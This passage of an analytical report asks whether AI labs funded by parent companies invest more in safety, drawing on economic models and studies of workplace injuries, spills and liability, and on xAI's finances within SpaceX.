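When the firm's own funds rise from $2 billion to $4 billion and *z* stays at 3, the accident probability falls from 10.6% to 8.6%. The firm spends only about $0.2 billion of the extra $2 billion on prevention and about $1 billion on production, and uses the remaining $0.8 billion to replace outside money. Prevention's share of total spending falls from 53% to 45% even though the firm has become safer, so a falling share doesn't prove that a firm is neglecting safety.

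If *z* then rises from 3 to 5, the accident probability rises to 11.7%. The firm now has twice as much of its own money as the firm in the first row, but it is more likely to have an accident.

How much money a firm needs also depends on the market. When *z* is 3, a firm with $12 billion of its own can pay for everything worthwhile, and its accident probability is 5%. When *z* is 5, it would need $28 billion to do so. With only $12 billion, it raises outside money, and its accident probability rises to 7.7%.

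More money won't lead the firm to reduce the probability of an accident below 5%, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose an accident would also do $80 billion of harm to other people, who couldn't recover it in court. A firm that counted the full $100 billion would spend $4.6 billion on prevention instead of $3 billion, reducing the probability to 1%. Legal shields that lower *S* widen the gap between these two amounts.

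### What the model suggests for a subsidized lab

If the model applies to AI labs, a subsidy from a parent company works like an increase in *W*, and strong demand for AI works like an increase in *z*. A subsidized lab should therefore be safer than an otherwise identical lab that is short of money in the same market, though this is an inference from the model, not a finding about AI labs. In the example, with *z* at 5, the richer firm has an accident probability of 11.7% and the poorer one 13.5%.

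But a subsidized lab may become less safe over time. Parents tend to give a lab more money when AI looks more profitable, so *W* and *z* rise together. If *W* doubles from 2 to 4 while *z* rises from 3 to 5, the accident probability increases from 10.6% to 11.7%. To keep it at 10.6%, the parent would need to raise the lab's funds to about $5.6 billion. Someone who saw only that the subsidy had doubled might wrongly conclude that the lab had become safer.

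The model also assumes that producing more isn't dangerous in itself, but a larger AI model may be able to do more harm, which makes a subsidy less reassuring. In the example, doubling the firm's own funds raises production spending by half. If the accident probability rose in proportion to production, the firm would have to spend about $0.4 billion more on prevention to keep that probability level, twice the increase it chooses.

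In the model, production and prevention compete only for money. In an AI lab they also compete for chips, researchers and time before a launch, and a parent company can't always buy more of these. The more valuable the next AI model looks, the harder it is to justify using scarce chips for safety experiments. So the result that an unconstrained firm stays at 5% regardless of the market probably doesn't apply to AI.

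### Debt and injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) tests whether companies with less money to spend have more injuries. It uses US government records from 2002 to 2009 for about 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. For the 7,918 workplaces that appear more than once, Cohn and Wardlaw could compare each workplace with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between workplaces, such as those between a warehouse and an office.

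When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, or one standard deviation, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. These increases are larger than the usual estimates of how much injuries change after a workplace unionizes or a safety inspector fines it.

The timing suggests that debt leads to injuries and not the reverse. Injuries were higher for at least two years after debt rose, but a company's future debt had no relation to its current injuries. Bad management could still cause both, if a company first borrows to cover its losses and then has more accidents.

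Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this relation disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. This doesn't fit the theory well, because cash is closer than debt to *W* in the model and so should have mattered at least as much. One possible explanation is that safety spending uses up cash, so a company that has just improved its equipment will have less cash and be safer at the same time.

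Cohn and Wardlaw also discuss an earlier study that seems to contradict theirs. In it, Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Their sample was small, and they didn't track how each company changed over time. They also measured safety by the violations that inspectors found, but a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule, and US inspectors visited fewer than 1.2% of workplaces in 2012.

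Other industries mostly show the same pattern as Cohn and Wardlaw's data. Rose found that airlines had more accidents when their operating margins were lower, and Nie and Zhao found more deaths at Chinese coal companies with more debt.

In an earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), Cohn and Wardlaw suggest why safety spending is easy to cut. A company has contracts to pay its lenders, workers and suppliers, but usually none that require it to replace an aging machine or hold a safety meeting. Cutting this spending also disrupts its plans less than closing a factory or dropping a product. Much long-term safety research at an AI lab is easy to cut for the same reasons.

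### Three sudden changes in cash

Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety, so that they could separate the effect of money from that of bad management. They matched workplaces at affected companies with similar workplaces at other companies and compared how their injury rates changed.

| Event | Matched workplaces | Estimated effect of a change in cash flow equal to 15% of assets | Main weakness |
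| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 2004 tax holiday let companies bring home foreign profits at a 5.25% tax rate | 949 pairs | 8.7% fewer injuries after a gain | Result only marginally significant |
| Credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, when some companies had large debts falling due | 575 pairs | 11.9% more injuries after a loss | The two groups were in different industries and on different trends |
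| Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell | 150 pairs | 8.4% fewer injuries after a gain | The affected workplaces belonged to only 19 companies |

The percentages in the table are larger than the effects Cohn and Wardlaw observed. They estimate that the tax holiday and the credit freeze each changed companies' cash by less than a third of the amount in the table. The measured changes in injuries were about 2.4% and 2.8% of the average rate.

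The credit freeze is the weakest of the three tests because the affected workplaces differed from the matched ones before the crisis. About 59% of the affected workplaces were in consumer industries, compared with 21% of the matched ones, and injury rates in the two groups were already following different trends. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the test twelve times, each time matching the groups on a single characteristic, such as size, debt or the earlier trend in injuries. Injuries rose more at the affected workplaces every time, and the result was statistically significant in eleven of the twelve tests. It is therefore unlikely that any one of those differences explains the result, though several together might.

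After the tax holiday, injuries fell mainly at companies with a lot of debt. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates imply no fall where debt was below about a tenth of assets. This fits the model, since a firm that already has enough money has no reason to change its safety spending when it gets more. An extra billion dollars from a cash-rich parent may therefore do less for safety than the same amount given to a lab that is struggling to raise money.

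### The nearest test of cross-subsidy

The oil-price test comes closest to measuring how a parent company's money affects safety in another division. Cohn and Wardlaw based its logic on Lamont's study of oil companies' investment. When oil prices rise, a company that produces oil has more cash to share with its other businesses. If injuries then fall at its non-oil workplaces, the likely reason is that headquarters sent some of the money there.

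Cohn and Wardlaw's main estimate is that each doubling of the oil price reduced injuries at oil companies' non-oil workplaces by about 2% of the average rate, compared with similar workplaces at other companies. It also implies that injuries would have risen by about as much if the oil price had halved.

The evidence is thin, though. Cohn and Wardlaw counted a company as an oil producer if either the injury records or a commercial database listed it as one. When they used only the injury records, the estimated effect on the injury rate shrank by more than a third and was no longer statistically significant, although a different statistical method still found a clear effect. They also removed only workplaces in oil and gas extraction, so any refineries would have stayed in the sample. A refinery's own prospects depend on the price of oil, so its safety spending might change even if headquarters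 sent it nothing. Cohn and Wardlaw adjusted for industry-wide changes, which should remove part of this problem. But confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing the industries of the 150 workplaces, so readers can't tell how serious it is.

If the result is right, a division's safety depends partly on how well its parent's main business is doing. By analogy, a bad year for the parent's advertising business could hurt an AI lab's safety work as well as its budget. The result doesn't show that a division is safer with a parent than without one.

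### Spills

Cohn and Deryugina tested their model on spills that companies or members of the public reported to the US Coast Guard between 1990 and 2012. Spills are in some ways a better comparison for AI accidents than workplace injuries, because much of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the company. They are also rare, as the average company had 0.11 spills a year and about 5% of companies had one in any given year.

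Companies had fewer spills when they had more cash flow, both that year and the next. The difference was very small. An increase in cash flow equal to 62% of a company's assets was associated with 2.6% to 3.3% fewer spills the next year. The relation was stronger for smaller companies, and there was some evidence that it was also stronger for companies with more debt, as expected if a shortage of money causes spills.

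Spills caused by operator error depended mostly on cash flow in the same year, while those caused by equipment failure depended mostly on cash flow the year before. Cohn and Deryugina suggest that tired or badly trained workers make mistakes quickly, while neglected machinery takes longer to break. If that is right, the delay makes it tempting to cut maintenance, because the company saves money before the damage appears.

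The model's other prediction, that better business opportunities lead to less prevention, matters most in a booming AI market, but their data support it only weakly. Spills did increase with sales growth and with Q, measured here as the ratio of a company's market value to its assets. But a rise in sales growth of one standard deviation, or 119 percentage points, went with only 1.6% more spills. A growing company also handles more material and so has more to spill, even if it hasn't cut prevention.

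Cohn and Deryugina then used the tax holiday and the credit freeze, as Cohn and Wardlaw had done, and found much larger effects. In the second and third years after the credit freeze, companies with large debts falling due had 0.025 to 0.036 more spills a year than matched companies, or 23% to 33% of the average company's rate. The tax holiday reduced spills by a similar number. But the companies that benefited from it had about 0.25 spills a year beforehand, more than twice the average, so their spills fell by closer to 12%.

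These larger estimates are also less certain. When Cohn and Deryugina matched each company with another in the same industry, the effect of the tax holiday shrank and was no longer statistically significant, although the result for the credit freeze held up. The two studies also share an author and two of their three events, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Together they support the claim that a shortage of money leads to more accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

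### Losing money may matter more than gaining it

In the model, losing a small amount of money harms safety as much as gaining the same amount helps it. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) instead found that workplace injury rates rose after states raised corporate taxes, but tax cuts had no similar effect. The study followed injuries at US workplaces from 2002 to 2011, when states raised corporate taxes 13 times and cut them 20 times. In the year after a tax increase, injury rates rose by about 6% compared with workplaces in states whose taxes hadn't changed. The increase was 9.4% when the comparison included only workplaces in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border.

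This seems to conflict with the fall in injuries after the 2004 tax holiday. The size of the tax changes can't explain why increases and cuts had different effects, because the average cut was slightly larger than the average increase. A possible explanation is that managers who lose money look for savings everywhere, while managers who gain money can give it to shareholders or spend it on growth, and nobody makes them restore what they cut before. If AI labs behave the same way, a parent that subsidizes a lab and later stops could leave the lab's safety work worse off than if it had never subsidized the lab.

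### Cuts inside a rich company

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 170. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents, partly blamed repeated decisions not to replace a worn valve. The refinery made these decisions under pressure to cut costs.

BP was one of the largest oil companies in the world, oil prices were rising, and it could easily have paid for a valve. But a refinery manager has to work within the budget that headquarters allows, and headquarters can keep that budget tight however much cash the company has.

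In the worked example, suppose *z* is 3 and a parent with unlimited cash gives a division a fixed budget of $4.24 billion. The division's best plan is to spend $2.00 billion on production and $2.24 billion on prevention, as the independent firm with $2 billion of its own does. The division's accident probability is also 10.6%, although the parent could reduce it to 5% by raising the budget to $12 billion.

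A parent may keep budgets tight because it suspects that managers will waste money or because it wants the cash for something else. Cohn and Deryugina mention an accusation that Kinder Morgan, a pipeline company with hundreds of spills in their data, kept maintenance spending low to pay its owners more cash. We can't tell from one accident and one accusation how often such things happen, but the Texas City accident shows that a rich parent's divisions don't always have the money they need for safety.

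### Nuclear plants that lost their protection

Safety at US nuclear reactors did not suffer when they were sold to owners more exposed to the market. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that they would skimp on safety.

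Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that utilities kept. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions after the sale, and their workers received less radiation. These reactors also produced more electricity, so they hadn't become safer by running less.

Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A nuclear plant costs little to run once it is built, so each day of operation at market prices was very profitable. A safety problem that closed the plant for a month would cost its owner that month's profits. A utility had less reason to worry about a shutdown, because regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs.

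In Cohn and Deryugina's model, the sales increased *S*, which can affect the probability of an accident more than money does. When *z* is 3, a firm with $2 billion of its own that would lose $30 billion in an accident has an accident probability of 7.4%. A firm with $4 billion of its own that would lose $20 billion has a probability of 8.6%.

The size of the improvement is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalyzed emergency shutdowns in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. It seems safe to conclude that selling the reactors didn't make these shutdowns more common, but whether it made them rarer is less certain.

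The comparison with AI labs is also loose. The sales changed how the plants earned money as well as who owned them, and Hausman thinks the change in earnings is what mattered. A subsidized lab resembles a regulated utility in one respect, since someone else covers its losses. If a safety problem delayed its next model, the parent could make up the lost revenue, while an independent lab might run short of cash. Fear of running short could make the independent lab more careful, but only if safety problems actually interrupt its business.

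Companies that run nuclear plants do spend more on safety when they have more money, because a regulator can shut a plant it considers unsafe. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator, or at a plant that was about to close and had few future profits to protect. She also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she assumed that plants with fewer small problems were less likely to have one.

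### Pressure to meet a forecast

Managers of companies with plenty of money can still feel short of it if investors expect a certain profit. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that US companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), puts the difference at about 12%.

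A shortage of money can't easily explain this. Companies that missed their forecasts presumably had a worse year than those that just met them, but they had fewer injuries. Caskey and Ozel think that managers who are close to a target try unusually hard to reach it. They found that among companies that just met their forecasts, those that made larger cuts to discretionary spending (which includes training and supervision) or produced more per employee had more injuries. Higher output can lead to injuries because employees skip precautions when they work faster and get tired when they work longer.

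Some of this might have happened even if nobody was aiming for the forecast, because a company whose staff worked unusually hard could have had more injuries and also met its target. But the link was weaker where injuries had worse consequences for managers: in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised the cost of insuring workers, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. We would expect this pattern if managers were trading safety for profit and did so less when the consequences were worse.

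*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* describes a study by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw that found significantly fewer injuries at companies after private equity firms bought them. Buyouts usually add debt, which on its own should have increased injuries. The researchers attribute the decline to companies being under less pressure to produce good quarterly results once they have no public shareholders, which may have outweighed the effect of the debt.

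A parent could give an AI lab similar relief by letting it miss its targets while it finishes its tests. But Alphabet, Microsoft and the other listed parents have profit forecasts of their own, and a parent that is slightly short of its forecast may look for savings in any division, including the lab. An independent lab that goes public would face the same pressure, without a parent to cover its losses in a bad quarter.

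## Does a parent company restrain a risky division or shelter it?

A parent that pays for an AI lab may also have to pay for the damage the lab does. This gives the parent a reason for caution that a small independent company lacks, because a company can't lose more than it owns. But a parent can put the lab in a separate subsidiary to avoid paying for that damage, and a division that expects its parent to rescue it has less reason to avoid mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from drug companies and chemical plants.

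### Too poor to pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm treats the accident as if it would cost only $30,000. As a result, such people and companies take up activities that are too dangerous to be worth it, and they take too little care while doing them. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then skimp on its safety.

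The worked example on accident prevention shows how much this can matter. A firm that spends *M* billion dollars on prevention has an accident probability of *e*^(−*M*), and an accident does $100 billion of harm in total. Suppose courts make the firm pay for all of it, up to the value of its assets, *y* billion dollars. If we ignore the effect of prevention spending on those assets, the firm minimizes *M* + *ye*^(−*M*), so it spends ln *y* billion dollars on prevention and the accident probability is 1/*y*.

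That is the result under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires the ideal $4.6 billion of prevention, the firm can avoid all liability by spending that amount, and it does so once its assets exceed about $37 billion.

| Assets the firm could lose | Accident probability under strict liability | Accident probability under negligence |
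| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 billion | 20% | 20% |
| $20 billion | 5% | 5% |
| $40 billion | 2.5% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 1% | 1% |

Insurance doesn't reliably solve the problem. A person with $30,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of coverage, since 70% of the premium would pay for harm he would never have to cover himself. If the law makes him buy it and the insurer can't see how careful he is, he may become less careful.

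Shavell suggests that making a third party liable can reduce the risk if that party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. The parent companies of AI labs have both the assets and the control. In the table, a lab with $20 billion of assets has a 5% chance of an accident by itself and a 1% chance if a parent with another $80 billion is fully liable.

This is a strong argument for preferring a rich parent to a small start-up. It is weaker when the alternative is OpenAI, which investors recently valued at a reported $1.25 trillion. Much of that value depends on future profits and might vanish after a disaster, so victims couldn't count on collecting it. But OpenAI's owners would lose it either way, so they already have a great deal at stake. If an accident did more harm than even Alphabet could pay for, the parent would be judgment-proof too.

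Even without a lawsuit, an accident at an AI lab could also damage the reputation of its parent's other products, much as a problem with Gucci's perfumes could hurt its handbags, whereas an independent lab risks only its own reputation.

### Dropping one project without closing the company

A company with several businesses can give one up and survive, but an independent lab that concluded its next model was too dangerous to finish might have nothing else to sell.

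The best test of this argument comes from drug development. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared established companies with "early stage" ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe enough to study further, Phase II trials test for signs that it works, and Phase III trials are meant to confirm this in many more patients.

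The early-stage companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their drugs then had much less promising Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, but more willing to drop a weak one if they had several in development.

The early-stage companies might instead have had worse drugs from the start. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a later analysis of more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that companies choose which compounds to test based on the expected market as well as scientific promise. A small company might sensibly test a drug that is unlikely to work if its market would be large. But Guedj and Scharfstein found that the pattern was stronger among early-stage companies with large cash reserves. Weaker science alone wouldn't obviously explain that,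 but managers' reluctance to drop a doomed project could, because cash lets them continue it for longer.

The result about cash complicates the idea that a well-funded lab is safer. Money may make a lab less likely to cut corners, but in a company with one product it also reduces the pressure to stop risky work.

It is less clear that a parent would abandon a dangerous AI model. The drug companies gave up candidates that looked likely to fail, but a dangerous model may look very profitable, and a headquarters that funds its most promising projects might keep funding it. To abandon the model, the parent would also have to see it as one project among several. If Alphabet's executives believed that AI would replace ordinary web search, they might be as reluctant to fall behind as the founders of an independent lab.

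### When managers expect a rescue

Managers can also become less careful when headquarters can move money between their divisions. Gautier and Heider, in *The benefit and cost of winner-picking*, model a company with two divisions, one of which has better prospects. Each manager can work hard to keep his machinery in good condition. If only the better division's machinery breaks down, headquarters moves the other division's working machines there. This is the most profitable choice, but the manager whose machinery still worked loses his job, while the one whose machinery failed stays on.

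Suppose hard work raises a division's chance of success from 50% to 80%. If the better division were a separate company, hard work would raise its manager's chance of keeping his job and earning his bonus by 30 percentage points. Inside the larger company, headquarters can rescue him whenever the other division succeeds, which happens 80% of the time if that division's manager works hard. His chance is then 90% if he is lazy and 96% if he works hard. Because effort now gains him only 6 points, headquarters has to offer him a bonus five times as large to get him to work hard.

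Headquarters takes the other manager's machines a fifth of the time, but it can make up for this by raising his bonus by a quarter, which costs it nothing extra on average. It can't make a similar correction for the manager it rescues. A court couldn't verify whose machines kept his division going, so he collects the same bonus either way.

A company could avoid this problem by paying its managers only when all the divisions do well. Gautier and Heider note that companies more often pay them for their own division's results. A parent that pays its lab's staff partly in group shares falls between these two approaches.

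*Reallocation of corporate resources and managerial incentives in internal capital markets* (Brusco and Panunzi, 2005) finds a different problem in the division that gives up its money. In their model, managers like having money to invest, and headquarters gives all the company's cash to whichever division turns out to have the better opportunities. A manager who expects to lose his division's cash has less reason to earn it.

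Suppose a dollar invested in the better-placed division returns $1.50 and a dollar invested in the other returns $1.20. A manager whose division has a 90% chance of being the better-placed one puts in about 8% less effort than he would in an independent company, while a manager whose division has a 10% chance puts in 88% less. These figures are extreme because headquarters in the model always leaves the other division with nothing. According to Brusco and Panunzi, the company loses most when one division earns a lot of cash now and the other has better prospects for growth. An advertising business that supports an AI lab fits that description well, so the lab's subsidy could gradually weaken the business that pays for it.

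Competition for headquarters' money can also make managers try harder. Gautier and Heider cite a model by Inderst and Laux in which managers of similar divisions do so because they need better projects to win funding. Effort therefore depends partly on whether managers think they can influence the funding decision. The head of an AI lab may feel sure of support whatever he does if the parent considers the lab essential.

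None of these models is about accidents. In the closest, Gautier and Heider's, managers put effort into maintaining machinery, and it seems reasonable to infer that a manager who can count on replacement machines will also do less to prevent accidents. But this applies to a lab only if its managers expect the parent to rescue them as well as the lab. If the parent would pay the damages and then fire the people responsible, the managers would still have good reason to be careful.

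### Keeping the damage inside a subsidiary

Limited liability means that a company's owners don't have to pay its debts once its assets run out. It protects parent companies as well as ordinary shareholders. This weakens Shavell's argument for a rich parent, because the parent's wealth encourages caution only if victims can collect damages from it.

A change in American environmental law let economists measure the effect. Under the 1980 law known as Superfund, the owners or operators of a contaminated site must pay to clean it up, even after it has closed. Cleanup costs average $43 million per site on the government's priority list, and some claims run to billions. The government sought $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, for example, but the company filed for bankruptcy and the government recovered only a fraction of that.

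Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for pollution cleanup that its subsidiary couldn't afford. In some regions, a parent could be liable as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others, it had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents in the regions with the broader rule protection that parents elsewhere mostly already had.

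Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions from subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% where a court ruling gave parents protection from liability. They used government records on the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and concentrated on waste released into the ground, which is the main concern of Superfund. They compared each plant's emissions before and after the ruling. They also adjusted for changes affecting the same parent or the same chemical, so a parent's general financial trouble shouldn't explain the result.

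Higher production doesn't seem to explain the increase in pollution, since Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment. But the rate at which plants changed their production processes to reduce pollution, for instance by modifying equipment, fell by 15% to 17%. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record keeping, didn't change. This suggests that parents became less willing to pay for prevention once they expected to escape more of the cleanup bill.

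Before the ruling, the affected plants had been doing more than the others to reduce pollution. We would expect this if the threat of liability had been working, but the plants may also have been running out of useful improvements to make, which would exaggerate the fall in their efforts afterward. A local economic shock is a less likely explanation because it should also have raised pollution at stand-alone plants, and Akey and Appel (2018) found no effect there in an earlier draft.

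Pollution rose mainly at financially weak subsidiaries, where the parent was most likely to have faced a bill. It also rose mainly at subsidiaries whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. By analogy, an indebted parent would be more tempted to neglect its AI lab's precautions than one with plenty of cash.

A later ruling had the reverse effect. The 2008 Apex Oil decision made it harder for companies to escape certain cleanup duties through bankruptcy, which left their lenders with more to lose. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that pollution then fell at companies that released the chemicals in question and were near bankruptcy. Lenders can charge more or refuse to lend, though they can't give orders as a parent can. What happened after the two rulings is good evidence that precautions depend on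 whether cleanup costs fall on someone with money and influence.

This doesn't prove that a subsidiary is more dangerous than an independent company. Akey and Appel compared parents that gained liability protection with parents that didn't. An independent lab's shareholders also have limited liability. If a subsidiary and an independent lab could each lose $20 billion, the model behind the table gives them the same accident probability.

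A parent can, however, run a large lab through a subsidiary that owns very little. It could keep the data centers and cash in another part of the group and send the lab money as needed. An independent lab of the same size has no other company to hold its wealth, so victims could normally claim more of it. Fines based on the whole group's revenue would make this arrangement less useful to the parent.

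Liability law can also discourage a parent from supervising its subsidiary. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent can appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set general policies without becoming liable as an operator. It is more likely to be liable if one of its own employees directly controls the facility. Superfund doesn't apply to AI models, but under a similar rule for AI, a parent could use budgets and targets to push its lab to launch early, and would have a reason not to send its own staff to run the safety tests.

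This protection doesn't cover the parent's own actions, so an AI lab that supplies its parent's main products is harder to isolate than a chemical plant. If the parent puts the lab's model into its own search engine or office software, people harmed by that product may be able to sue the parent directly.

### Where chemical companies put their dirtiest work

If parent companies value limited liability, they might put their most dangerous activities in subsidiaries. Lee and Bansal (2024), in *Sweeping it under the rug*, looked for this pattern in the 67 largest chemical manufacturing groups based in the United States. Subsidiaries in such groups often own further subsidiaries, forming several layers. Dow Chemical, for example, had 33 US subsidiaries in five layers in 2013.

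An extra corporate layer can protect the parent. Someone seeking compensation may have to pursue several companies in turn, possibly in different jurisdictions, before reaching one that can pay. It also becomes harder to prove that the parent took part in running the site. The public may also not connect a subsidiary to its parent, since about 30% of the subsidiaries in the study had names quite different from their parent's.

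Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 sites, including offices, warehouses and factories. Only 6% did heavily polluting work, according to a summary by the Strategic Management Society, and these tended to be in the lower layers of the corporate hierarchy. Lee and Bansal also followed 1,186 polluting facilities from 2010 to 2019. Each additional layer between a facility and its parent was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, weighted by the chemicals' toxicity.

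Part of this may have innocent explanations. A chemical company that grows by buying other manufacturers may leave them as subsidiaries, which puts their factories lower in the group than the parent's own offices. Parent companies may also give more attention to the plants closest to them.

But the pattern depended on the law in the parent's home state. Among parents based in states with weak environmental rules, a site's layer made almost no difference to the probability that it was a heavy polluter. Among parents based in strict states, the probability rose with each step away from the parent. This difference is harder to explain by the history of acquisitions, and it fits the idea that parents use subsidiaries as a shield. But the locations come from a single year, so the study can't show that parents moved polluting work to more distant subsidiaries in response to stricter rules.

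For AI labs, the study is mainly a reason to look at legal structure. A lab that is just a department of its parent has no separate legal existence, so it can't shield the parent from liability. If a parent moved its riskiest AI work into a distant subsidiary with few assets, the chemical industry's record would be a reason for suspicion.

### Who benefits from a safer model

A parent may also improve safety by using what its lab makes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer model.

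In the model, the AI provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses then decide how much more safety training to do themselves before competing for customers. Accidents raise a business's costs by *b*/*N*^β for each unit it sells, where *N* is the total amount of useful safety training and β is how quickly training reduces accidents. If a business trains on *k* examples of its own and the provider has trained on *n*, then *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful for any particular task.

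The provider may do too little safety training because it pays for the training before it bargains over the fee, and its customers keep part of the benefit. The provider's bargaining power, φ, is 1 if it can capture the whole benefit. If customers pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves, the provider uses only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as many examples as would maximize the combined profit of the provider and its customers. When φ and ρ are both one half, it uses a quarter of that number.

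The effect on the final product is smaller than this suggests. While customers still do some training of their own, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so *N* stays the same. The training costs more in total, because each customer repeats work that the provider could have done once for everyone. If the provider does all the training, doing too little makes the products less safe. But competition between customers pushes the provider to do more, because a business with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals and will pay more for that advantage. With enough competition, the provider may even do more training than is best for the industry's profits.

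Tsoy doesn't consider a provider that belongs to one of its customers, but his equations suggest what would happen. Suppose the provider has five customers and its parent owns one of them. The provider counts the whole benefit to that business and half the benefit to each of the other four. In the example, its safety training rises from 25% to 36% of the best amount, and would reach 100% only if the parent owned all five. So the shortfall in safety training should be smaller when a parent uses its lab's model in its own products, and smaller still if the lab sells little to outsiders.

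This inference assumes that the parent acts as one company and that the lab's managers don't put their own division's results first. Even if both assumptions hold, the parent might keep some safety improvements for its own products, because a safer model would also help rivals that buy it.

Tsoy finds that making the provider legally responsible for accidents doesn't always increase safety training. If the law shifts existing liability from customers to the provider, training doesn't change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability increases training if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the added costs can shrink the market enough to reduce training. These results assume that everyone can pay what they owe, the assumption Shavell questioned.

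Tsoy's model covers toxic language, bad advice and similar failures, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing its customers, but it has much less reason to pay to prevent someone else from using the same AI model to attack strangers. A parent company that uses the AI model in its own products has much the same incentives.

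## What has happened to safety commitments at AI labs owned by larger companies?

xAI, which makes Grok, comes closest to showing how the same lab behaves with and without a parent. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, after almost three years in which it had raised its own money. Its best-known safety failures happened before the merger. Elon Musk ran both companies before the merger and still does, which makes the case more informative about money than about control.

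Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have long paid for AI work with money from their other businesses. All four published safety frameworks by the date they had promised. But Google and Meta have loosened internal checks to launch products faster, even though neither was short of money.

### Starlink's profits and xAI's costs

SpaceX divides its accounts into three segments. Space builds and launches rockets, Connectivity is mostly the Starlink satellite internet service, and AI includes xAI, its data centers and the social network X. In 2025, Connectivity made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the AI segment lost $6.4 billion and accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending.

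Starlink and xAI belonged to separate companies in 2025, and xAI had its own investors and lenders, so these figures don't show that Starlink was paying for xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that SpaceX rewrote its accounts for earlier years to include xAI because the same person had controlled both companies.

Starlink couldn't have covered xAI's costs anyway. The table compares each segment's capital spending with its cash earnings, which are profit before interest, tax, depreciation and a few smaller items such as staff share awards. The figures come from the prospectus for SpaceX's public share sale in June 2026.

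| Segment | Cash earnings, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Left over, 2025 | Left over, first quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connectivity | $7.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Space | $0.7 billion | $3.8 billion | −$3.2 billion | −$1.4 billion |
| AI | −$1.2 billion | $12.7 billion | −$14.0 billion | −$8.3 billion |

In 2025, the rocket business alone would have used up Starlink's surplus. In the first quarter of 2026, the three segments together spent about $9 billion more than they earned, and the group's cash fell by $8.9 billion. SpaceX had accumulated losses of $41.3 billion by then, so most of that cash must have come from investors and lenders. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026), the company already owed $29.1 billion and hoped to raise up to $75 billion by selling shares.

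Most of the money for xAI comes from people who buy SpaceX's shares or lend to it, so The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) overstates Starlink's role when it calls Starlink the cash machine that funds everything else. xAI is still an owned lab, because SpaceX's headquarters raises the money and decides how to share it. Starlink probably helps by making SpaceX easier to invest in. But SpaceX has to raise money from outside investors, as the independent labs do, so it protects xAI less than a parent with a large surplus of its own could.

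### Is the AI segment still subsidized?

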